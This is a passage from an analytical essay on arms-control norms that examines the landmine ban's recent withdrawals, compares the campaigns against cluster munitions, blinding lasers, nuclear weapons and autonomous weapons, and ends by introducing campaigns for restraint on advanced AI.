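The survey also counted 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 by mines and other leftover explosives, 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. Civilians made up 84 per cent of them. Myanmar (1,891 casualties) and Syria (1,602), both outside the treaty, accounted for half the total. The casualty total is a poor measure of compliance because it includes people hurt by unexploded shells and by mines laid long ago. Syria's casualties rose by more than half, mainly because people were returning home after the Assad government fell.

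### Members that kept the ban under fire

The survey found new landmine use by five governments: Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Of these, only Ukraine belongs to the treaty. The survey also found new use by armed groups in Colombia, India, Pakistan and nine African countries, including Mali, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Ten of those twelve countries are members. Their governments are fighting enemies who lay mines, but none is on the list of governments that lay them. This is better evidence of restraint than the total of 162, because these armies are at war and have an obvious excuse to use mines.

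A sceptic can reply that mines are less useful to a government than to guerrillas, because a government has to keep roads and fields open and, like the Philippine government, may want the villagers on its side. This probably explains part of the restraint, but not every commander with an isolated base to protect would have decided against mines on their own.

The survey also found evidence of new mines in Bangladesh and Sudan and on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, but could not confirm who had laid them. All four countries are members. Sudan's defence ministry told the treaty's meeting in late 2026 that it remained committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims, and blamed the war waged by its paramilitary opponents for spreading contamination, according to allAfrica's *Le ministère de la Défense appelle à un soutien international accru*.

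### Can a treaty bind states that never joined?

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), which examines the mine ban and the International Criminal Court, the political scientist Adam Bower argues that a treaty can achieve a good deal without the great powers, whereas realists expect it to achieve little. In his view a treaty creates social expectations as well as legal duties. It is part of international law, which nearly all governments accept, so its rules carry some of that system's authority. Members meet every year, publish reports and comment on what other states do, and over time others come to judge even non-members by the treaty's terms. Bower claims only that the holdouts then change some of their conduct and start to explain the rest.

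This is an effect of the treaty only if the holdouts gave up something they would otherwise have done. The United States is the best case to examine because its policy is well documented and changed often.

| Year | President | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | The United States would join by 2006 if it had alternatives to mines |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | It dropped the goal of joining, but would stop using mines that do not deactivate themselves after 2010 |
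| 2014 | Obama | It would not make or buy anti-personnel mines, or use them outside Korea |
| 2020 | Trump | Commanders could again use self-deactivating mines outside Korea |
| 2022 | Biden | The limits of 2014 returned |
| 2024 | Biden | The United States would supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | The general prohibition on use ended |

The latest change to US landmine policy came in a Pentagon memo of December 2025, according to FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington. Every president had set the policy by executive decision, which the next one could undo. FCNL (2022) had urged Congress to write a ban into law, with no regional exceptions, but Congress didn't.

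These reversals are hard for realists to explain, because the threat to South Korea did not change to match the policy shifts of 2014, 2020 and 2022. Policy changed with the party in power, so beliefs about the weapon, or about America's standing, clearly mattered. The reversals are also evidence against the view that the norm was firmly established in Washington. Support for it still depended on the president, so it was far from the stage at which people stop arguing about it.

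American use of mines changed less than American policy on them. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States fought for two decades in Afghanistan and for years in Iraq, and its only known use of anti-personnel mines in that time was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. That restraint held under George W. Bush, whose policy allowed mines. Bower's argument predicts something like this. But American troops in those wars were mostly patrolling towns and roads, where their own mines would have got in their way, so they may not have lost much by not using them.

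American restraint did not last once the war in Ukraine made it harder to maintain. Biden had restored the limits in 2022, but in November 2024 he approved sending mines to Ukraine, Common Dreams reports. His officials said that the mines would deactivate themselves within a short time and that Ukraine had agreed to keep them away from populated areas. They evidently felt some need to justify the decision, but the mines still went to Ukraine.

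American forces may also have resumed laying mines themselves. The 2026 survey cites visual evidence that they may have dropped anti-vehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. The White House would not comment. The treaty allows anti-vehicle mines, but the system in question, Gator, normally scatters anti-personnel mines with them. The evidence so far identifies only the anti-vehicle mines. Gator is one of the mixed munitions that the United States tried to protect at Oslo in 1997.

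### Exports, Korea and Russia

Exports fit Bower's argument better. China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Korea all stayed outside the treaty but announced that they would not sell anti-personnel mines abroad, and open trade between governments almost stopped. Shame may have contributed, but the loss of customers would have had this effect without it. Every new member promised not to buy mines, and by the early 2000s well over a hundred states had done so. A manufacturer in a holdout state lost those sales whatever its government thought of the norm. The treaty therefore affected states outside it, but this effect works through the market and does little to stop a government from making mines for its own army.

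Restraint on exports has weakened. The United States broke its own moratorium for Ukraine, and Polish officials have suggested selling mines to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

The two Koreas show how little the treaty influences armies that face each other across a fortified line. OhmyNews' *국제지뢰금지운동 "북한군, DMZ에 지뢰 인위 매설... 정전협정 위반"* reports that a mine injured three South Korean soldiers south of the demarcation line in September 2026. The UN Command and the South Korean army concluded that North Korean troops had laid it on purpose. North Korea told the UN Security Council that the South had staged the incident. Because it was answering a charge that it had broken the 1953 armistice, its denial is not evidence that it respects the mine ban. South Korea says it has made no new anti-personnel mines since 2011.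 But its defence ministry refused to confirm this for 2025, as it had in earlier years, and it plans to mass-produce a mine-scattering artillery shell from 2030 or 2031.

Russia is the clearest case against Bower's argument. It suspended exports in the 1990s, when it had little reason to refuse, but has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. The treaty's purpose was to stop people using mines, and twenty-five years of other states' disapproval made no visible difference once Russia wanted mines to hold a front, though a defender of Bower can fairly say that he never promised full compliance from the great powers. Russia's conduct also made treaty membership riskier for its neighbours.

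### The five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. Two weeks later Finland's government announced that it also intended to leave. All five parliaments approved withdrawal by wide margins.

| Country | Vote in parliament (for–against) | Notice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 66–14, April 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
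| Lithuania | 107–0, May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 81–1, June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 157–18, June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 413–15, June 2025 (lower house) | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five withdrawing states gave Russia as the reason. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) calls this the largest number of withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

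Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, and production could start at the end of 2026. That would be more than 20,000 for every kilometre of its borders with Russia and Belarus, though it might not lay them all there. Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, about as many as it destroyed after joining the treaty in 2012. None of the five states that withdrew is among the governments that the 2026 survey found laying mines.

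These governments were also slow to join. Lithuania became a full member in 2003, Estonia in 2004 and Latvia in 2005. Poland signed in 1997 but ratified only in 2012, the year Finland joined. By then Finland was the only EU country that had not signed, and in the 1990s its officials had called the mines essential, so it is unlikely to have joined because it had no use for them.

The five states fit the cascade account's description of late joiners, who had more to lose and needed more pressure. In terms of the inequality *b* + *s*(*n*) > *c*, the pressure to join could outweigh the military loss while Russia seemed a manageable neighbour, but not once the estimated loss had grown. A sceptic could explain this without social pressure, since the three Baltic states joined NATO in 2004 and may simply have felt safe. That explanation fits Finland less well, because it gave up its mines while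 outside NATO and took them back after joining.

### Article 20 and Ukraine's "suspension"

Article 20 of the treaty requires a government to give six months' notice before withdrawing and bars it from leaving during an armed conflict. The government must send the notice, with a full explanation of its reasons, to the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council.

The negotiators wanted the rule to stop governments from dropping the ban when they were most tempted to use mines, but it also means that a government that thinks it might need mines in a future war has to leave before that war begins. The five exits are therefore partly precautions, and a government could reasonably give notice without having decided to lay any mines. Poland's order for 15 million mines is much better evidence of its intentions than its withdrawal is.

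President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawing Ukraine from the treaty in June 2025, but Ukraine's withdrawal cannot take effect while the war lasts. In July Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The 2026 survey found that Ukraine has been using anti-personnel mines and also making them, including 3D-printed mines and mines dropped by drones.

Under the Vienna Convention, the general law on treaties, a state may suspend a treaty if the treaty permits it or if all the other parties consent. The mine ban has no provision for suspension, and the other parties have not all consented. Ukraine also cannot rely on Russia's mine-laying as a breach, because Russia never joined the treaty. Its best argument is that circumstances have changed fundamentally since it joined. The Vienna Convention allows that ground only for changes the parties did not foresee, and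 the negotiators of the mine ban plainly foresaw war. They banned use "under any circumstances" and wrote a special rule for members in armed conflict. At Oslo they also refused the United States a right to withdraw in a national emergency, which is close to what Ukraine now claims.

Canada, the United Nations and legal experts reject Ukraine's suspension of the treaty, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The legal case against Ukraine is strong, but the moral case is harder to make because the rule denies an invaded country a weapon that the invader is using against it. The governments that wrote the rule accepted this because they thought a ban with an exception for emergencies would protect nobody, since any war is an emergency for at least one side.

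### How the other members responded

The members met in Geneva in the first week of December 2025, before any of the withdrawals had taken effect. They expressed regret about the five planned exits, but they rejected Ukraine's suspension and reaffirmed that the treaty's obligations apply during armed conflict, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia had also sent formal objections to the UN Secretary-General. The members took a harder line on Ukraine, even though it was at war and the five were not, because withdrawal is a legal right that they could only regret, while accepting a suspension would have let any member set the treaty aside.

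Nobody has imposed a penalty, however, and the objections have so far done Ukraine no visible harm. It received 28 per cent of all international funding for mine action in 2025, though donors would have found it hard to cut that money without leaving Ukrainian farmers to live among mines.

Campaigners have been blunter. When the survey for 2025 came out that December, Human Rights Watch (2025) called on members to take strong action against both the withdrawals and the new use of mines. The ICBL had already demonstrated at the members' conference in Cambodia in November 2024 against the American decision to supply Ukraine with mines. It failed to stop the supply or any of the withdrawals. The ICBL-CMC, which runs the joint campaign against mines and cluster munitions, has since turned to asking world leaders to prevent Poland and Finland from starting production. That aim is more modest but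 still useful, because preventing production would leave armies with fewer mines to lay.

Lebanon joined the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention in the spring of 2026, during an armed conflict. Human Rights Watch (2026) presented this as an example to the region's remaining holdouts, which include Egypt, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines, told a meeting in June that the accession sent a powerful message that no exceptional circumstances could justify anti-personnel mines (Norwegian People's Aid, *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Geneva, 15-18 June 2026*, 2026).

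Joining probably did little to weaken Lebanon's defences, however. The country has large minefields that Israeli forces laid, and its army has little prospect of stopping an Israeli attack with mines of its own. Like Cambodia and Croatia in 1997, it had more to gain from clearance than to lose from the ban. Still, its decision shows that insecurity alone doesn't keep governments from joining.

The members met again in Geneva from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Zambia presiding. Croatia formally declared itself free of mines there. It had signed the treaty on 4 December 1997, soon after its war ended.

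### What the sceptic and the norm theorist each make of this

To a sceptic, the exits are close to a controlled test, because the threat grew while the treaty's text stayed the same, the campaign continued and most of the world still belonged. The members who felt the threat most left. Eight members had a land border with Russia: the five leavers, Ukraine, Belarus and Norway. Five of the eight have withdrawn, and a sixth, Ukraine, claims to have suspended the treaty. None of the more than 150 other members has left. A border with Russia predicts the withdrawals better than any measure of campaign strength or social pressure would have.

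Norway is the exception that deserves attention. It shares almost 200 kilometres of border with Russia, belongs to NATO and has stayed in the treaty. It was also in the core group that prepared the ban, and it hosted the negotiations in Oslo. A norm theorist would say that abandoning mines had become part of how Norwegian governments see their country. A sceptic would point out that the border is short, remote and far from any large city, so Norway loses less by going without. Both are plausible, and with a single country there is no way to separate them. (Belarus has stayed too, but it is Russia's ally and has no reason to mine that border.)

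Norm theorists emphasise that more than 160 governments remained and that those that left felt obliged to justify themselves. The first point is subject to the selection problem that Downs and his colleagues described, because most of those governments face no enemy that mines would stop. Finnemore and Sikkink treat such justification as evidence of a norm, but Article 20 requires a departing government to explain itself, so an explanation proves only that the government followed the procedure.

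Better evidence for the norm comes from what governments did voluntarily. When the four ministers recommended withdrawal, they promised to keep respecting humanitarian law and protecting civilians. Ukraine, fighting for survival, could have quietly broken the treaty, and few governments would have punished it. Instead it claimed a legal right to suspend the treaty, which drew formal objections from its own supporters. It evidently thought that open violation would do it some harm. Even so, the norm had more effect on how Ukraine described its conduct than on what it did.

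### Are the exits contagious?

A cascade can in principle reverse. If social pressure grows with the number of members, each withdrawal slightly reduces that pressure and makes the next withdrawal easier. Five governments gave notice of withdrawal within eight weeks, which looks like a small cascade.

But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states were all reacting to Russia, and all except Finland acted by agreement. Finland began reviewing its membership in late 2024, before the other four announced anything, so it wasn't simply copying them. A shared threat and ordinary coordination between allies would produce the same dates.

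The Russian threat alone can't explain why the five waited three years after the full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 to leave. By early 2025, Russian minefields had held up Ukraine's 2023 offensive, the United States had sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, Lithuania had just left the treaty on cluster munitions, and doubts about American protection were growing. The American transfer and Lithuania's withdrawal were examples set by other governments. Imitation may therefore have affected when the five left and made it easier to leave together, even if Russia was the reason they wanted to.

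The clearest sign of contagion would be an exit by a member that faces no new threat. No such member had left by late November 2026, nine months after Poland's withdrawal took effect. If pressure to belong had been holding the whole membership together, some of the less committed governments should have begun to leave by now. They most probably don't want to, because membership requires them to give up so little.

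The norm's practical reach could also shrink without any state withdrawing from the treaty. The Pentagon dropped its general prohibition in the same month that the Baltic withdrawals took effect, and South Korea has become less open about production. Polish exports would matter more than either change, because governments that wanted anti-personnel mines have had few reputable suppliers for almost thirty years. A supplier inside the European Union would make the mines easier to buy for both members and holdouts.

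## How the explanations fare on other weapons campaigns

Campaigners and friendly governments have tried to outlaw several other weapons since the late 1980s, and their results differ enough to test explanations that scholars based mainly on the mine ban. The results to compare are how many states join a ban and whether the states that own the weapon, and might use it, change what they do. Both matter because a treaty can have many members without affecting any of the weapon's main owners.

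| Weapon | Value to the major powers | How visible the victims were | States that joined | What the main possessors did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (banned 1995) | Low for blinding, high for other military lasers | None to show, but an injury anyone can imagine | More than 100 | Joined, and kept their other lasers |
| Cluster munitions (banned 2008) | High | Very visible, often years after a war | 112, plus 12 that have only signed | Stayed out; several still make or use them |
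| Nuclear weapons (banned 2017) | Very high | Survivors of the 1945 bombings and of later tests | 75, plus 26 that have only signed | All nine stayed out |
| Autonomous weapons (campaign since 2013) | High and rising | Hard to identify | No treaty yet | The United States and Russia opposed binding rules |

### Blinding lasers: a ban the great powers joined

Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on lasers that blind soldiers at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The ICRC took up the idea in 1989 and over the next two years held four expert meetings on the technical, medical, psychological and legal issues. It made little effort to rouse the public or shame governments. Human Rights Watch and other NGOs joined in later, but their campaign was much smaller than the one against mines. In October 1995 the Vienna conference adopted the laser ban by consensus as a new protocol to the CCW, though it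 could not finish its work on mines.

Armies had hardly used blinding lasers, so campaigners had no survivors to bring to the conference. They instead argued that everyone can imagine going blind and that no artificial eye restores sight. Visible victims clearly helped the mine campaign, but a ban can succeed without them.

The cascade account has little to explain here. The great powers agreed to the ban during the negotiations, so they had no growing group of early adopters to copy. The United States, Russia and China have all since joined.

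The state-interest account does better, because states with military lasers gave up one use of them and kept the rest. About thirty countries' armed forces had taken an interest in lasers, which can measure distances, guide bombs and disable a tank's sensors. The protocol does not restrict those uses. France and Germany wanted to prohibit deliberate blinding as a method of war, but the United States and Britain wanted a narrower rule against weapons designed to blind permanently, and the narrower rule was adopted.

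However, the United States had opposed a ban at first, which it would have had no reason to do if blinding lasers had obviously been worthless. The experts seem to have persuaded officials that the weapon was cruel and dispensable, much as public pressure made some governments reconsider their mines. So persuasion contributed here too, although it was mostly private and the officials had little to lose by agreeing.

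### Cluster munitions: the rewards of going first

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters many small bombs. Some fail to explode and then injure people for years, as mines do. Campaigners said they were effectively landmines, an example of what Price calls grafting. But armies valued cluster munitions more than mines, because one shell or bomb can hit troops, vehicles or guns spread across a large area. American and British forces used them in Iraq in 1991 and 2003.

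NGOs founded the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003. After one attempt to start negotiations in the CCW failed in 2006, Norway took the issue to a separate forum, as Canada had done with mines. Governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008, and it took effect in August 2010. It bans use, production, transfer and stockpiling, and gives members eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025).

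Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, compares the early stages of this campaign with those of the mine ban. She agrees that both norms cascaded, but argues that the cascades began earlier than Finnemore and Sikkink's model allows, and for different reasons. In her view, the early adopters wanted to be seen as leaders rather than to copy their peers, and campaigners praised them for leading instead of shaming them into joining. She also argues that a norm can take off because great powers oppose it, not just despite their opposition.

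Two press releases that Petrova cites show how campaigners used praise. In March 2008, before the final negotiations, the coalition published one headed "A Strong African Voice Is Needed", and that September it announced in another that Africa was continuing to lead the way. A government that accepts this description of itself has a reason to live up to it. The coalition also used shame, accusing nine governments in February 2008 of trying to weaken the draft so that the United States could go on using the weapon. It seems to have praised governments it hoped would lead and criticised those getting in the way.

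Petrova's argument suggests a change to the inequality *b* + *s*(*n*) > *c*. In that version, the social pressure *s*(*n*) is weakest when few states have joined, so the first adopters are hard to explain unless joining was already worthwhile for them. If leading brings prestige, there is also a reward *l*(*n*) that shrinks as more states join, because the sixtieth government to ban a weapon cannot claim to be a pioneer. A government then joins when

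*b* + *l*(*n*) + *s*(*n*) > *c*.

On this version, a ban could spread quickly at first and then slow down, once it is too late to lead but before pressure to conform is strong. This explanation would fit Canada's behaviour in 1996 better than imitation does. It also explains how opposition from a great power might help a ban spread, since defying Washington makes a small state's leadership more noticeable. But a government that values the weapon highly would still have no new reason to join late.

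### Who kept their cluster munitions

The cluster munitions convention has 112 members, compared with 162 for the mine ban. Another 12 states have signed without ratifying, and the convention's supporters often include them to give a total of 124 members. Growth has nearly stopped. Vanuatu was the only country to join in 2025, and a review paper from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) lists slower accession among the convention's challenges.

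Members of the cluster munition ban have mostly kept their promises. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that 42 of them have destroyed their declared stocks, which held 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million small bombs, and that there has been no confirmed use by any member since joining. In *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, Petrova (2018) rejects the realist view that only militarily useless weapons get banned. The members' record supports her, because these governments gave up a weapon that worked. Britain, for example, had used cluster munitions in war, and Petrova elsewhere describes it as having turned from a "spoiler" into a champion of the ban.

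The states that use cluster munitions most are outside the convention. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) names Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The weapon killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025. Attacks, as opposed to old unexploded bombs, caused 946 of those casualties, all in Ukraine and Myanmar. Russia doesn't accept that it is breaking any norm. According to The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*, it has long argued that the weapons are lawful and that the harm comes from using them improperly.

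Humanity & Inclusion, the international name of Handicap International, counts eighteen countries that still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to. Five of them, Brazil, Greece, Romania, Turkey and Ukraine, belong to the Mine Ban Treaty, and a sixth, Poland, did until February 2026. These countries faced two similar campaigns, run by many of the same people, but accepted only the mine ban. The difference in the weapons' value can explain this, although the calmer politics of the late 1990s may also have made the mine ban easier to join. Differences in democracy, region or national character can't explain it, because the countries are the same in both cases. Thailand, which also belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty, used cluster munitions against Cambodia in 2025.

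Petrova also argued in 2018 that the two treaties had restrained American policy and damaged its legitimacy. Some evidence at the time supported this. In 2016, for instance, the White House blocked a transfer of cluster bombs to Saudi Arabia. The restraint has since weakened a great deal. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the yearly UN resolution supporting the convention, and only Russia voted with it, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). In August 2026 the State Department told Congress about a plan to send almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies. Bulgaria, as a member of the convention, has promised not to transfer the weapon.

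Israel's restraint didn't last either. It announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to produce them for the United States. Neither country was bound by a treaty banning the weapon. Stigma may have made the weapon harder to keep while demand was low, but it did not restrain either government once demand rose.

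### Lithuania leaves

On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Twelve days later it joined Estonia, Latvia and Poland in recommending withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty. Tamar Gabelnick, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition (2025), said that Lithuania's decision to leave the cluster munitions convention was already visibly affecting that treaty, and warned of "a wider domino effect".

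The order of events fits her warning, but there is little evidence that one exit led to another. Lithuania's second exit came from the same fear of Russia as its first. Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland had never joined the cluster munitions convention, so they could copy Lithuania only by leaving a different treaty. No other state had left the convention by the time its members met in Laos in September 2026.

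That record is probably no better than the mine ban's, despite that treaty's five withdrawals. Most of the countries that felt threatened had never joined the cluster munitions convention, so few were left to withdraw. Only two members, Lithuania and Norway, had a land border with Russia. Norway, which had led the negotiations for this ban, stayed in, as it did with mines.

### The nuclear ban: many votes and no possessors

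The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) followed the mine campaign's method closely. It argued from the humanitarian consequences of using the weapon, worked with governments that had no nuclear arms, and accepted a treaty without the great powers. In July 2017, 122 governments voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty bans developing, testing, producing, possessing, transferring, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

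Rutherford gave two reasons why earlier nuclear abolitionists failed: they could not put survivors in front of governments, and the weapon mattered too much to national security. ICAN changed the first. Survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and nuclear tests spoke at its events and in the negotiations, and the treaty obliges members to help victims. Yet none of the nine nuclear-armed states joined, which suggests that national security was the important reason, at least for those states.

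The nuclear-armed states have, if anything, moved away from disarmament. They held about 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and some are modernising or enlarging their arsenals, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A norm may help explain that, but it would be much older than the 2017 treaty.

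The nuclear ban also tests the idea of a tipping point. By 30 November 2026 it had 75 members and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). The members make up about 38 per cent of the world's states, more than the third that Finnemore and Sikkink suggest as a minimum. Yet adoption has slowed rather than sped up. The first fifty ratifications, which the treaty needed to take effect, took about three years, and the next 25 took about six. The slowdown doesn't contradict Finnemore and Sikkink, because no critical state backs the norm, but their threshold didn't help predict it.

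These numbers also don't fit a simple version of the state-interest account. Almost every state without nuclear weapons had already renounced them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, so joining the new ban didn't weaken its defences unless it relied on an ally's weapons for protection. If having little to lose militarily were enough to make states join, well over a hundred of them should have done so by now. Some probably feared annoying a nuclear-armed partner, which is an interest but not a military loss. Others may have had no strong view and no campaign at home to make them act, and even an easy commitment needs somebody to push it through a ministry and a parliament.

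The slow ratifications also limit Petrova's argument. Great powers opposed this treaty more strongly than they had opposed the ban on cluster munitions, so a government could gain at least as much attention by leading. That may help explain the 122 votes, but it wasn't enough to get as many governments to ratify.

### Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of talks

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a human approving the strike. NGOs started the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and governments began discussing these weapons in the CCW the following year. Several of the organisers had campaigned against mines and cluster munitions, and they used the same methods again: expert reports, lobbying in capitals, a memorable slogan and a demand for a treaty.

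Support for limits on autonomous weapons has grown a little like early support for a mine ban. About thirty governments wanted a ban on autonomous weapons in 2020, and more than 100 wanted a new treaty by November 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (LB.ua, 2026). But these figures count support for different things, as the mine figures did. The treaty now under discussion would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, which is easier to support than a total ban. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for negotiations, more than the 141 that had voted for a mine ban in the autumn of 1996. The mine ban was ready for signature thirteen months after the 1996 vote.

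The CCW's members began their five-yearly review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Campaigners wanted them to agree to negotiate a protocol within one year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) criticized some states for "weaponizing" the consensus rule. Russia obstructed stronger limits, and the United States refused to support binding rules. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so under the final text experts will "develop" an instrument over two years, Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The experts can also recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

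*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, and they now have a mandate to develop one. But the two states that objected most can still block whatever the experts produce.

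Campaigners could pursue a treaty outside the CCW. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after a single failure, while this one had stayed for two five-year cycles. It has now stayed for a third. The pandemic explains part of the delay. A more lasting reason is that a separate treaty would lose the states whose weapons worry campaigners most. The mine treaty still cleared fields in Cambodia and Croatia without the great powers, but a treaty among countries that don't build autonomous weapons would accomplish much less.

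### Why the landmine script fits badly

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer question the main argument of the campaign against these weapons. Campaigners had called mines and cluster munitions indiscriminate because neither can tell a soldier from a child, and they used the same argument against autonomous weapons. That argument implies that an autonomous weapon becomes acceptable once it can tell the difference. Better sensors and software could therefore defeat the case for a ban, whereas no engineer could have made a buried mine discriminate. Rosert and Sauer recommend that campaigners put human dignity first and argue that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is.

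That argument is harder to refute, but it is also harder to illustrate with photographs. Mines produced recognisable injuries that hospitals could count. A missile that selected its own target leaves the same wounds as one that a pilot aimed, so even an injured survivor may not know that an autonomous weapon was responsible. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information often does not establish how far a human was involved in a particular attack.

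A mine is also an object that an inspector can pick up, whereas a drone may operate autonomously on one flight and not on the next. This makes it difficult to say which weapons a ban on autonomous weapons would cover. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, favours a legal duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, which avoids defining a category of weapon. But governments can disagree about what is meaningful, and the rule lacks the simplicity that helped the mine ban spread. Sauer thinks such a rule is feasible, though difficult to achieve in the CCW.

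These are problems with the script, and a better one might win over more governments, though not obviously the main military powers. Autonomous weapons can react faster than an operator, keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, and need fewer people. The war in Ukraine has made these advantages more valuable. Ukraine itself was among the governments that supported or could accept a protocol in Geneva, which seems surprising for a country so dependent on drones. It may sincerely want limits that also bind Russia, but it also risked little by saying so in a forum where Russia had a veto.

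### Scoring the three accounts

| Weapon | Outcome | Cascade account | Advocacy account | State-interest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Number joining | Poor: no early group to imitate | Partial: experts persuaded officials, with little public pressure | Good: members gave up little |
| | Possessors' conduct | Poor: they agreed at the outset | Partial: the United States changed its mind | Good: they kept every other use of lasers |
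| Cluster munitions | Number joining | Partial: a fast start, but for the prestige of leading | Good: praise and a separate forum | Partial: some members gave up a useful weapon |
| | Possessors' conduct | Poor | Partial until about 2020, poor since | Good |
| Nuclear weapons | Number joining | Poor: adoption slowed after one third | Partial: a treaty, but slow ratification | Partial: many states with nothing to lose stayed out |
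| | Possessors' conduct | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Autonomous weapons | Number joining | Unclear: rising support, but nothing to join | Partial: the campaign put the issue before the UN | Unclear |
| | Possessors' conduct | Poor | Poor so far | Good |

The state-interest account predicts how states that have the weapon behave in all four cases. Its success would count for less if observers had judged each weapon's value only after seeing which states gave it up. That objection is fair for blinding lasers but doesn't apply to the other three weapons. Everyone knew before 2017 that nuclear-armed states valued their arsenals, and armies had used cluster munitions on a large scale before 2008.

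No explanation accounts as well for the number of states that join. States can join when they would lose little militarily, but the nuclear ban shows that this isn't enough. Campaigning and the prestige of leading seem to decide whether governments with little at stake join. The campaigns also differed in other ways, including the decade in which each took place, so four cases can support this reading but not settle it.

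### The causes nobody takes up

All four weapons had a campaign, but most weapons never get one. In *"Lost" Causes*, which she introduced in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter asks why only some issues attract global attention. She gives a large role to the best-connected organisations in a field, which other groups look to when deciding what to work on. For weapons, these are mainly the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. Both worked on mines and blinding lasers, but neither prioritised shells containing depleted uranium, a dense metal that pierces armour. No treaty negotiations on those shells followed.

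The campaign against autonomous weapons began in the same way. Scholars had been warning about them since the early 2000s, and in 2009 some of them founded a committee to press for controls. Politicians paid little attention until Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012, and the international campaign started the following spring. The danger hadn't changed much in those few months, which suggests that the new sponsor made the difference.

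This supports the advocacy account, since it suggests that an issue makes no progress without the right organisation behind it. It also creates a selection problem like the one Downs and his colleagues found in treaties. If gatekeepers prefer causes they expect to win, their record exaggerates what campaigning can do. They do sometimes choose hard targets, such as autonomous weapons. But depleted uranium shells are very good at destroying tanks, and an experienced campaigner might well have concluded that armies would never give them up. In that case the weapon's military value would have decided the outcome before any government had to take a position.

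## Who is asking for AI restraint, and which governments have responded

The case for restraint on advanced AI has many prominent supporters, unlike the case against depleted uranium shells. Scientists, religious leaders, legislators and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked governments to stop the development of the most capable systems, or at least prepare to slow it. By early December 2026, legislators in Washington and London had introduced bills for a ban, but neither had become law. No national government was known to have banned or suspended advanced AI development, whereas Belgium banned landmines in March 1995, before there was any treaty to join.

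### What the campaigners want to stop

Some campaigners want a ban on superintelligence, which usually means AI that far outperforms any human at nearly every intellectual task. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it, at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be developed safely and controllably. The ban could therefore end, but the statement gives no way to measure support or consensus, and people who disagree about the danger would probably also disagree about when to lift the ban.

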